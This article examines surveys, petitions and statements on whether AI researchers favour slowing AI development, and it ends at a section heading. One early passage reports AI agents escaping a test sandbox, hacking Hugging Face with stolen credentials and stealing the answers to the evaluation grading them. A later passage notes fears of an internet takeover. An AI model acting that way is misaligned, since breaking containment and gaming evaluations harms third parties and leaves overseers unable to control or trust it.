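# Do AI researchers want AI development to slow down? Surveys, petitions and motives

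## The dispute over the pace of AI and who takes part in it

People who build artificial intelligence disagree publicly about how fast to develop it. Some want to slow down so that safety research, security and law can keep up. Others want to press ahead because they expect large benefits, doubt that rivals would wait, or think the dangers are exaggerated. For years the calls to slow down came mainly from sceptics, academics and people fighting data centres near their homes. In the summer of 2026, co-founders and chief scientists of the leading companies took up the call, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

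Most of the argument concerns frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which train the most capable general AI models. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which these companies or anyone else develops more capable AI. A pause is a narrower measure, a temporary halt to developing AI above some level of capability. Many people want one without the other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

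### How the argument reached the companies

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a closed test environment. They had then hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*.
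- 28 July 2026: more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support work on the tools that a slowdown would need.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei called for slower development, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed the idea, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
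- 30 November 2026: Amodei proposed legislation, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits of their own on the same day, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*.

The July escape set off much of what followed. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that two OpenAI models, one newly released and one an internal prototype, used a previously unknown software flaw to get from the test environment to the open internet. They used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face's live systems and take the answers to the cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving the models. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. According to Semafor, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it was the first security incident he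 had felt "very viscerally" and that the firm had stopped training the model.

The mood had begun to change before that. On 4 June, Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated way to pause. It did so because its AI model, Claude, was by then writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, rather than because of an escape.

### The case for slowing down

The argument for slowing down starts from the need for more time to work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend, and on methods for monitoring what a system does. Both are unfinished. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved either well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote in a comment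 on the staff statement that new models arrive every couple of weeks, that each one raises the stakes of misuse or misalignment, and that the countermeasures may not keep pace.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems, would make the shortage worse. If one generation of models helps to build the next, the interval between generations shrinks, and the new generation can then help more than the old one did. A company might produce a markedly better model every six months and need four months to study each one properly. If the interval fell to three months and the study time stayed the same, the next model would be ready before anyone had finished examining the last. Amodei (2026) thinks this process has started. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, chiefly because of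 its growing ability to build its successors.

That calculation assumes that safety work does not speed up too, which is questionable because AI agents also help people who study alignment. But this need not weaken the case for slowing. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a commenter who used to think a slowdown pointless but changed their mind after seeing how much agents had accelerated the best safety researchers. If a month of safety research now produces more than it used to, an extra six months is also worth more.

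Amodei says the idea of pausing "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive, cheat or mount cyberattacks to any significant degree, so there was little to learn from studying them. He considers current models a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong, and believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This argument is reasonable for laboratory work but weaker for laws and treaties, which take years to arrange, so work on them would have had to begin well before the models became alarming.

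The argument is also about institutions. When Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed the staff statement, he wrote that democratic processes should decide how fast AI advances, and that this is impossible while the public and policymakers lack information about what the companies are training. The autumn brought some evidence that these processes are slow. VandeHei and Allen observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had a voluntary accord between the companies and no new law.

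AI researchers who see a serious risk differ widely on how large it is. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Both figures are personal judgements.

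### The case for speed

Slowing AI development would also delay its benefits, and the people who want to slow down mostly admit this. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of an illness for which a cure arrived only a few years later. If he is right, a one-year slowdown could mean another year of deaths that faster work would have prevented. In mid-September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against slowing down, saying "Run as fast as you can." The Guardian reported the remark, and Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relayed it.

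Many politicians care most about which country gets there first. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the country cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead in AI nothing else would matter. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, used the same reasoning to argue against hurried regulation. If the premise about China holds, the argument shows that stopping alone is useless or worse, but not that speed is good. Someone can accept it fully and still wish that everyone would slow down together. The staff who signed the July statement described the pressure against slowing alone in similar terms.

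Others think the danger is overstated. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the best-known AI researchers, told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the incidents with runaway agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test software (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). On that view, the July incidents were engineering failures that call for better engineering.

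Amodei interprets the same event differently. He is less alarmed by the gap in containment than by what the agents did after they escaped, when they attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. LeCun's explanation accounts well for how the agents got out but less well for the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei, however, is extrapolating from an episode in which, as he concedes, no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

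A separate objection concerns the concentration of power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and said he was surprised by how much doom he found in the discussion. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules with fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a start-up cannot. Advocates of safety rules reply that small models carry their own risks, especially models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

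### Five groups under one name

Reports about what "AI researchers" want often mix several kinds of people, whose jobs give them different information and different things to lose.

Company staff are all the people a frontier AI company employs. Company leaders are the founders and chief executives who decide how fast the company moves and speak for it in public. Safety staff test models for dangerous behaviour and look for ways to prevent it. Capability staff make models more able, for instance by designing their training. Many other employees, such as lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, do no research.

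Academic researchers are a different population. Surveys usually reach them through their publications, so a useful term is "published AI researcher", meaning someone a survey team sampled because they wrote AI papers. Most work in universities, and a minority work at the companies. A typical published AI researcher has no say over what OpenAI or Anthropic trains next and may never have worked with an unreleased model.

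ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* described the July statement as a letter from more than 1,250 AI researchers, but some of the signatories were not researchers. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day it appeared. It includes chief scientists and research engineers, but also a recruiter, a public-sector account executive and a content producer. The opinions of these last three may be sensible, but they are not evidence of what researchers think.

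Safety and capability staff are also hard to tell apart. Hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI have the title "Member of Technical Staff", which does not show which kind of work they do. The kind of work people do also does not determine their opinion. The July signers include people who list their job as pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote about once wishing that big improvements in training were easier to find, and now half wishing they were harder.

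### Why the famous names are a poor guide

About a dozen people dominated the coverage in 2026. Andrew Trask, using LinkedIn figures from 28 July, put the combined workforce of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at 26,259, which excludes Meta, smaller companies and universities. Reporters could quote people such as Amodei and LeCun against each other whether researchers were evenly divided or nineteen in twenty agreed with one of the two, so the coverage doesn't show how researchers' opinions are split.

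In late July 2026, Axios reported that America's "AI architects" were converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary. Semafor covered the same petition and Altman interview but reported that technology leaders had diverged, because it compared Altman with Zuckerberg. Both descriptions fit the people the reporters chose, but neither was based on a count of how many leaders held each view.

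The attention a statement gets is also a poor measure of how many researchers agree with it. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, one of the posts drew more than 172 million views. The accusation was the opinion of one employee at a company of more than 5,000, though a senior colleague, Hubinger, publicly supported it. The best-known advocates of speed that autumn were even further removed from AI research: a treasury secretary, a speaker of the House and the head of a chipmaker.

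Leaders' public positions are an especially uncertain guide to what their own staff think. In the week that Zuckerberg complained about doom, Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the staff statement and warned that AI was advancing faster than society might be ready for. OpenAI's Altman did not sign, but he said in an interview published the same day that developers might need to slow themselves down, as AFP's *AI leaders call for industry slowdown after security scare* reported. Neither Zuckerberg's article nor Altman's missing signature is good evidence of what researchers at their companies think.

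How many people in each group want AI development to go slower, go faster, or stay at its present pace? Do they form two opposed camps, or do most of them stand somewhere in between? Why do people who would prefer slower development keep doing the work that speeds it up? Answering these questions takes surveys, petition signatures compared with the size of each group, and attention to who was able to respond.

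## What it can mean to favour slowing down

The number of researchers who want AI development to slow down depends on what counts as wanting it. According to the headline of Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* (2026), the signers of the July staff statement asked for a slowdown, but the article's first sentence describes a request for tools that would make one possible if necessary. An employee who is happy with the present speed could agree to the request for tools and reject a request for a slowdown.

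At least six attitudes get reported as support for slowing down, and each needs its own question.

| Attitude | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Preferring slower progress worldwide | Would humanity be better off if AI progress slowed equally for all developers? |
| Wanting one's own company to slow alone | Should your company slow down even if its rivals do not? |
| Conditional support | Should your company slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same? |
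| Wanting the means to slow later | Should governments prepare ways to slow AI development in case this becomes necessary? |
| Wanting a pause or ban now | Should all developers stop training more capable AI systems now? |
| Wanting more safety research | Should AI safety research get more money and staff, with other AI work continuing at its present speed? |

The question about worldwide progress concerns an outcome, so someone who answers "slower" may still oppose every practical way of getting there. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked published AI researchers a version of this question in 2023. They told respondents to assume that a change in speed would affect every project equally, so nobody had to worry about losing to a rival. The researchers disagreed about the answer. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*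 (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably hold AI back quite a lot. He also worries that real international restraint could concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments.

Wanting one's own company to slow down alone is more demanding, especially if the company has no lead. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead" from "dropping out of the race". A company four months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to four months on extra safety work without falling behind, while a company with no lead falls behind as soon as it slows down. Unless the question specifies which is meant, someone who answers "yes" could be endorsing either. Someone who answers "no" may still dislike the present speed but expect a less careful company to take over the lead.

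Supporting a slowdown only if others join implies that a person objects to losing ground, not to slowing down itself. It does not imply that they expect rivals to agree. Their answer is also hard to interpret unless the question names the rivals. Two people could both say yes to a slowdown "if others do the same" while one is thinking of Google and the other of China. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* (2026), a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a pledge in which employees would stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough staff at every frontier AI company made the same promise. The proposed list includes the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, but the proposal leaves open whether Western staff would still take part without them.

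Favouring a slowdown can mean wanting the means to slow down later, which the July statement calls for and Carlsmith describes as "building the brakes". Someone who answers "yes" in this sense thinks a slowdown might one day be necessary, but not necessarily that it is needed now. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, for example, said in a comment preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* that he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet.

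Proposals for a pause or ban differ in what they would stop and for how long. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a 2025 poll in which 67% of US adults favoured a pause on AI able to outperform people at most tasks, to last until stronger rules existed. A 2025 statement by the Future of Life Institute, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, asks for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. A person might support one of these proposals but not the others, for example by wanting to outlaw superintelligence while still wanting today's chatbots to improve as fast as possible. Some polls combine proposals. Common Dreams reported in September 2026 that more than two-thirds of US voters agreed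 with a plan to pause advanced AI development and also ban superintelligence completely, but that result doesn't show how many would have accepted only one of the two measures.

Support for more safety research is the easiest of the six to mistake for a wish to slow down. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise such research compared with the present, without mentioning speed, so people could favour more of it whether or not they wanted a slowdown. A company can hire extra safety staff without slowing its other work, though moving them from capability teams slows capability work somewhat. Grace Atwood, who signed the July statement at Anthropic, even used the term "slowing down" for a shift towards safety, writing that it should mean redirecting effort and not reducing the pace of research.

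Pollsters can measure some of these attitudes separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) has one score for slowing AI development and another for banning advanced AI, each the average of three items on a scale from 1 to 7. This is better than a single yes-or-no question, but the score for slowing down still mixes the aim with the method. One item is about public campaigns to slow AI, and the other two are about government regulation to slow it. Someone who strongly supports the campaigns but strongly distrusts the regulation would get 7, 1 and 1 once opposition is scored in reverse. Their average of 3 is below the midpoint of the scale, so they would appear mildly opposed to slowing AI even though they strongly favour it.

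### One engineer, four polls

A hypothetical engineer trains large models at a frontier AI company and thinks the next few generations of AI could become dangerous. She would accept slower work at her own company if its main rivals verifiably slowed down too. She wants governments to start building the means of verification, and she wants more safety research in the meantime. But she does not want her company to slow down alone, because she expects a less careful rival to overtake it. She also opposes a pause today, because nobody could yet verify that the others had stopped.

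Her views are consistent. She rejects a unilateral slowdown and an immediate pause because both lack the guarantee that her support depends on, and she wants the tools because they could provide it. Her answer on the pace of worldwide progress would depend on whether she thinks AI is already moving too fast. thezvi described holding a similar position until the Hugging Face break-in. They wanted more resources for safety work and groundwork for slowing down later, but no forced slowdown yet.

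Four polls could report her like this:

| Poll question | Her answer | Likely headline |
|---|---|---|
| Should your company slow its work on more capable models, whatever its rivals do? | No | AI engineers reject slowdown |
| Do you support an immediate pause in training the most powerful AI? | No | AI engineers oppose pause |
| Would you support a slowdown that covered every leading developer and that inspectors could verify? | Yes | AI engineers back slowdown |
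| Should governments develop the tools needed to slow AI down? | Yes | AI engineers call for brakes on AI |

If a thousand engineers all shared her views, four separate polls would show no support for a lone slowdown or an immediate pause, but unanimous support for a verified slowdown and for the tools to make one possible. A reader who saw all four headlines might wrongly conclude that the profession was deeply divided.

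The question "Should AI development slow down?" would be worse than any of these questions, because a respondent would have to guess which kind of slowdown the pollster meant. People fill such gaps in different ways. In *What Do People Really Think About AI*, the research firm Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, and half agreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Among those who had considered only the effects on individuals, 62% had agreed. Among the 36% who had also considered society, 31% had agreed and 39% had disagreed.

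Second Raven's result shows that the respondents were not all judging the same thing. It doesn't prove that thinking about society makes people more negative, because the interviews took place after respondents had answered, and some may have been finding reasons for an opinion they already held.

### Why a signature is not a survey answer

A petition offers one fixed text, which people can sign or not. They can't answer "no", "only if China agrees" or "don't know". Those who don't sign may disagree, or they may be busy, nervous or unaware that the petition exists. Surveys also have problems with non-response, but they record disagreement among the people who do reply.

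Organisers also write the text to attract signatures. In thezvi's view, the July statement went about as far as it could without losing signers, partly because it asked for preparation and was vague about how bad the dangers might be. Such wording brings together people who want different things. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote of being afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Both supported the same request, but readers can't tell from the total how soon either would want a slowdown.

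A public signature can also annoy a manager or win the approval of colleagues, and some people may sign mainly because someone they admire has done so. In akrolsmir's copy of the list, 267 of the 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names, presumably because they saw some disadvantage in appearing publicly.

The LessWrong proposal argues that promising to stop work is a stronger statement than merely believing that research should slow down, because the person stands to lose something. An employee who walked out could lose their job, and one on an H-1B visa, a US permit tied to an employer, would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Refusing to sign such a pledge would therefore be weak evidence of what someone thinks about the pace, since they could desperately want a slowdown and still be unable to risk deportation for it.

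### What signers of the 2023 pause letter meant

The pause letter of March 2023 called for a pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In *Why They're Worried*, a course paper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec (2023) asked early signers why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly every early signer from MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signers.

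Almost none of these people had much hope of a pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer had expected one. Some had serious objections to the letter itself. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text.

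Most wanted to raise an alarm. Some, including the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, hoped to reach regulators. Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Others wanted the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious.

People whose signatures counted as support for a pause also wanted very different AI policies. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought nobody could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop its work, and asked instead for the ability to inspect training data and methods.

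Some signers did mean what the letter said. Reiner thought it particularly wise to step back and let everyone breathe. Every signer who replied agreed that AI was developing too fast without restraint. Within this group, a signature was therefore good evidence that someone preferred slower progress worldwide, but poor evidence that they expected, or even wanted, a six-month halt. Struckman and Kupiec's questionnaire distinguished some of these views by asking separately whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

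The study can't show how common each motive was. The 37 people who chose to reply were a tiny and unrepresentative part of the more than 50,000 who had signed by then, and the extra emails to MIT skewed the sample further. The interviewees also included retired academics, law professors and chief executives, so we can't infer the motives of company staff in 2026 from theirs. But a few clear cases are enough to show that people, including respected experts, sign texts they disagree with.

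### How wording and reputation change the answers

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. Naming a proposal's famous supporters can produce one, because the proposal stays the same. If answers change when a survey asks about slowing down alone instead of together with others, that is not a framing effect, because those are different proposals.

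On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the 2023 letter, then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 69% did. Mentioning the leaders may have raised support, but wording made little difference when YouGov later compared three versions of the question, one of which included a statement of opposition. Support ranged only from 58% to 61%, according to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The differences between these versions were smaller than the fall from 69% between the two polls.

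Rethink Priorities ran its own poll that April, which mentioned only "some" technology leaders and added that others disagreed. In that poll, 51% supported a pause. The more neutral wording may have lowered support, but 20% of respondents were neutral, and different answer options or a different sample could also explain part of the gap. In all these versions, supporters of a pause clearly outnumbered opponents.

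Mentioning China can change the answers more. In a poll by the advocacy group America's New Majority Project, the share of Americans who wanted policies for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Half still preferred limits. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most US voters would choose stricter rules even at the risk of losing the country's lead. But mentioning China can turn a question about slower AI into one about slower American AI, and many people would answer those questions differently.

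All of these polls asked the general public. AI researchers know far more about the subject, but wording affects them too. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked 774 researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation on the same terms, and that forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years.

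Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem more distant. Some people may also have thought about when employers would replace their staff, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

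In a cleaner test from the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would outdo humans at every task. They gave half the respondents a set of probabilities and asked for the year in which each would be reached, and gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probabilities. Both versions call for the same beliefs about the same event, but the 50% point was 17 years away in the first and 34 in the second.

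Grace and colleagues expect framing to matter more when questions are complex. Asking whether AI should go faster or slower is much simpler than asking for a forecast of this kind, so researchers' answers about pace may depend less on wording than the dates they predict. Even so, a percentage from any single wording is less certain than its statistical margin of error suggests.

People also adjust their answers to protect their reputation, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. Rethink Priorities notes that this could work in either direction with AI risk, since some people may hide their worries for fear of seeming unhinged and others may exaggerate them for fear of seeming naive. It looked for signs of this bias by asking people what they thought others believed, on the theory that they would answer more frankly about others than about themselves. Only 9% of respondents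 said that AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, but on average respondents guessed that 18% of the population thought so. They may have underreported their own fears, or merely misjudged everyone else's.

The pressure on company staff probably varies with the employer. Concern may be the respectable answer at Anthropic, whose chief executive publishes essays about the dangers, but may feel disloyal at Meta, where Zuckerberg complains about talk of doom. A confidential survey with the same questions at both companies would reduce that pressure, but only if employees believed it was confidential.

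## A direct question to published AI researchers about pace

In October 2023, 675 published AI researchers answered a question about how fast they would like AI to progress. Grace and colleagues included it in the survey that also produced the forecasts discussed above. They asked which rate of "global AI progress" during the following five years would leave respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", and got these answers:

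| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7% preferred slower progress and 38.4% preferred faster progress. The most popular single answer was "somewhat slower", but the faster side was larger overall because people who wanted AI to go much faster outnumbered those who wanted it to go much slower by more than three to one. A headline that reported only the most popular answer or only the totals would be accurate but could mislead.

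The lead for faster progress is small enough that sampling error alone could have produced it. Grace and colleagues excluded 29 people who had answered "other". The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of people if the total is 646 but not if it is 675, so the larger figure evidently includes those 29. Of the 646, 248 favoured faster progress and 224 favoured slower. The 95% interval for the lead runs from about 10 points in favour of faster progress to about 3 points in favour of slower.

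### An assumption that removes the race

The question included the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both cut their speed in half. The leader stays ahead, and the rival now needs a year to reach where the leader is today. The same applies to American and Chinese developers. Respondents who followed the instruction therefore had no reason to choose faster progress, or reject slower progress, for fear that someone else would get there first.

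Politicians who argue for speed usually say that rivals won't wait, but 38.4% of these researchers wanted AI to speed up even though nobody would have fallen behind rivals in a slowdown. They may have been thinking of medical cures or considered the dangers small, but the published results don't include their reasons.

The 34.7% is the share of respondents who preferred slower progress worldwide. It doesn't measure how many would have backed a unilateral slowdown or a pause.

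Some respondents may have ignored the instruction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, says the survey team tested its questions on people who talked through their thinking as they answered. That should have caught the worst misunderstandings, but a hurried respondent could easily skip a sentence about a world so unlike the real industry. If many did, worries about rivals probably pushed some of them towards "faster".

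"Global AI progress" is also a broad phrase. A researcher might want faster progress in medical imaging but slower progress in the general-purpose models that frontier AI companies train. Respondents could choose only one answer, and some of the 29 people who chose "other" may have done so for this reason.

### Who answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey. It collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

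To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to only some respondents. About a quarter of the 2,778 respondents answered the one about pace. The team chose at random who saw it, so those who answered should resemble the whole group, apart from sampling error.

The respondents were active researchers, but not necessarily senior ones. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. The team invited recent authors regardless of their topic or employer.

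Neither the preprint of January 2024 nor the journal version of October 2025 breaks down the answers about pace by employer, region or how much respondents had already thought about AI's dangers. A breakdown by employer would be especially useful, because it could show whether researchers in industry and universities want different speeds. Grace and colleagues do report that the two groups gave the same median estimate, 5%, for the risk that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. But people who agree on that risk can still disagree about pace, because one may find a 5% risk intolerable while another thinks the 95% chance of avoiding such an outcome justifies hurrying.

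The breakdown by how much respondents had already thought about the subject is confusing even for the questions where it exists. In one appendix table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In another, the median estimate among people who had thought more is 5%, so at least half of them put the chance at 5% or lower. If both tables describe the same people, at least one is wrong. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, so other researchers may be able to resolve the discrepancy and apply the same breakdown to the question about pace.

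### More safety research without slower progress

Researchers agreed much more about safety research than about speed. Of the 1,329 respondents whom Grace and colleagues asked about safety research, 70% wanted it to have a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022.

Many of these people can't have wanted AI to slow down. Only 34.7% of respondents preferred slower progress, while 70% wanted more safety research. Even if everyone in the first group was also in the second, roughly another 35% of respondents must have wanted more safety research along with progress at the current speed or faster. The true figure is higher if some who preferred slower progress did not want more safety research.

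This combination is consistent, because a researcher may think that more safety work would make fast progress acceptable. Grace and colleagues also defined safety research broadly, as any research aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks rather than improving its abilities. Their examples included long-term existential risks and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. Half of the respondents saw an additional example about reducing bias in AI models, which made no significant difference to the answers. So the 70% includes people with quite different worries, some of whom may never have thought about slowing AI development.

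### What the other 85% might think

Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not answer. If their opinions differ from the respondents', the results have non-response bias, which a larger sample with the same response rate would not fix.

Of the researchers invited, 15% responded, and 34.7% of those preferred slower progress, which is about 5% of everyone invited. The views of the other 85% are unknown, so the share of all invitees who preferred slower progress could in principle be anywhere from about 5% to about 90%.

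| If this share of non-respondents prefers slower progress | Then this share of all invitees does |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 22% |
| 34.7% | 34.7% |
| 53% | 50% |
| 100% | 90% |

Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, the survey shows only that between 5% and 90% of those invited preferred slower progress, and between 6% and 91% preferred faster progress. These ranges are wide enough to fit almost any claim about what AI researchers want.

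The extremes are very unlikely, though. For the true figure to be 5%, more than a third of respondents would have to prefer slower progress while none of the 15,681 non-respondents did. That could happen only if people's opinions about pace almost completely determined whether they responded. Most people ignore surveys for more ordinary reasons. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said she was invited but didn't take part because she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email her asking for more work.

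It was also hard to tell from the invitation what the questions would be, because the team described the topic as "the future of AI progress". The team offered $50, or an equivalent reward, for a survey that took a median of about 16 minutes. It decided to pay everyone after a trial in which people offered money responded at a substantially higher rate. Payment helps by attracting people who don't care much about the subject.

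The number of people who opened the survey also suggests that its questions drove few people away. Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened it and 492 of them left without answering anything. The other 15,189 non-respondents, about 97% of the total, never opened it, so the questions can't have put them off. Among those who started answering, 95% finished.

Some of the 97% may still have guessed what the survey would ask, because the emails linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers and their institutions. A reader called lilly, commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* by Grace (2024), argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI's risks, and that these researchers may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. This is a reasonable worry, and if lilly is right, the survey probably overstates support for slower progress.

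### What the checks for bias found

Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference was in employment, with industry researchers 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

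Gaps of this kind distort the results less than they seem to. If 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, about 18% of respondents would. If 20% of industry researchers and 40% of academics preferred slower progress, the share preferring it would then be about 36% among respondents and 34% among non-respondents. Even this large hypothetical difference of opinion would distort the survey by only about two points.

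The team tested whether these characteristics were associated with different forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task and how good or bad the results would be. Most were not, although women expected less extreme outcomes and people with a first degree from Asia expected such machines 11 years sooner. Neither version of the paper reports the same test for preferred pace, so the check is less useful for that question.

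A more serious danger is that people answered because they had strong opinions about AI. AI Impacts accepts that researchers who work on AI's existential risks are probably more likely to take part. It argues that they are too few to change the main results, because only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It also points out that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole group, 5%.

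The second argument works for a median but not for the question about pace, where every extra supporter of slower progress raises the percentage. We can use the first argument to test the result. If everyone in the 10.3% preferred slower progress and we excluded them all, about 27% of the rest would prefer slower progress and about 43% would prefer faster progress. This test is harsh, since a fair sample should include some people with a strong interest in the subject, and some of them surely want AI to go faster.

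Other people may avoid the survey because they dislike what others do with the results. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI and attention to long-term risks at the expense of other problems. AI Impacts says this tiny poll might suggest that roughly 10% of non-respondents declined for such reasons, but doubts that the true figure is so high. If it were 10%, and if all of those people opposed slower progress while the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share preferring slower progress would be about 32% instead of 34.7%.

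These calculations can't rule out a larger bias. But for a majority of invitees to prefer slower progress, 53% of non-respondents would have to prefer it, 18 points more than among respondents. The true figure seems far more likely to be between 25% and 45% than near 5% or 90%, although that range is a judgement, not a statistical result.

The response rate was ordinary. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A larger survey of AI researchers, published by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025, had a response rate of 4%, according to AI Impacts, which was comparing a competitor's survey with its own.

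### Objections to the questions

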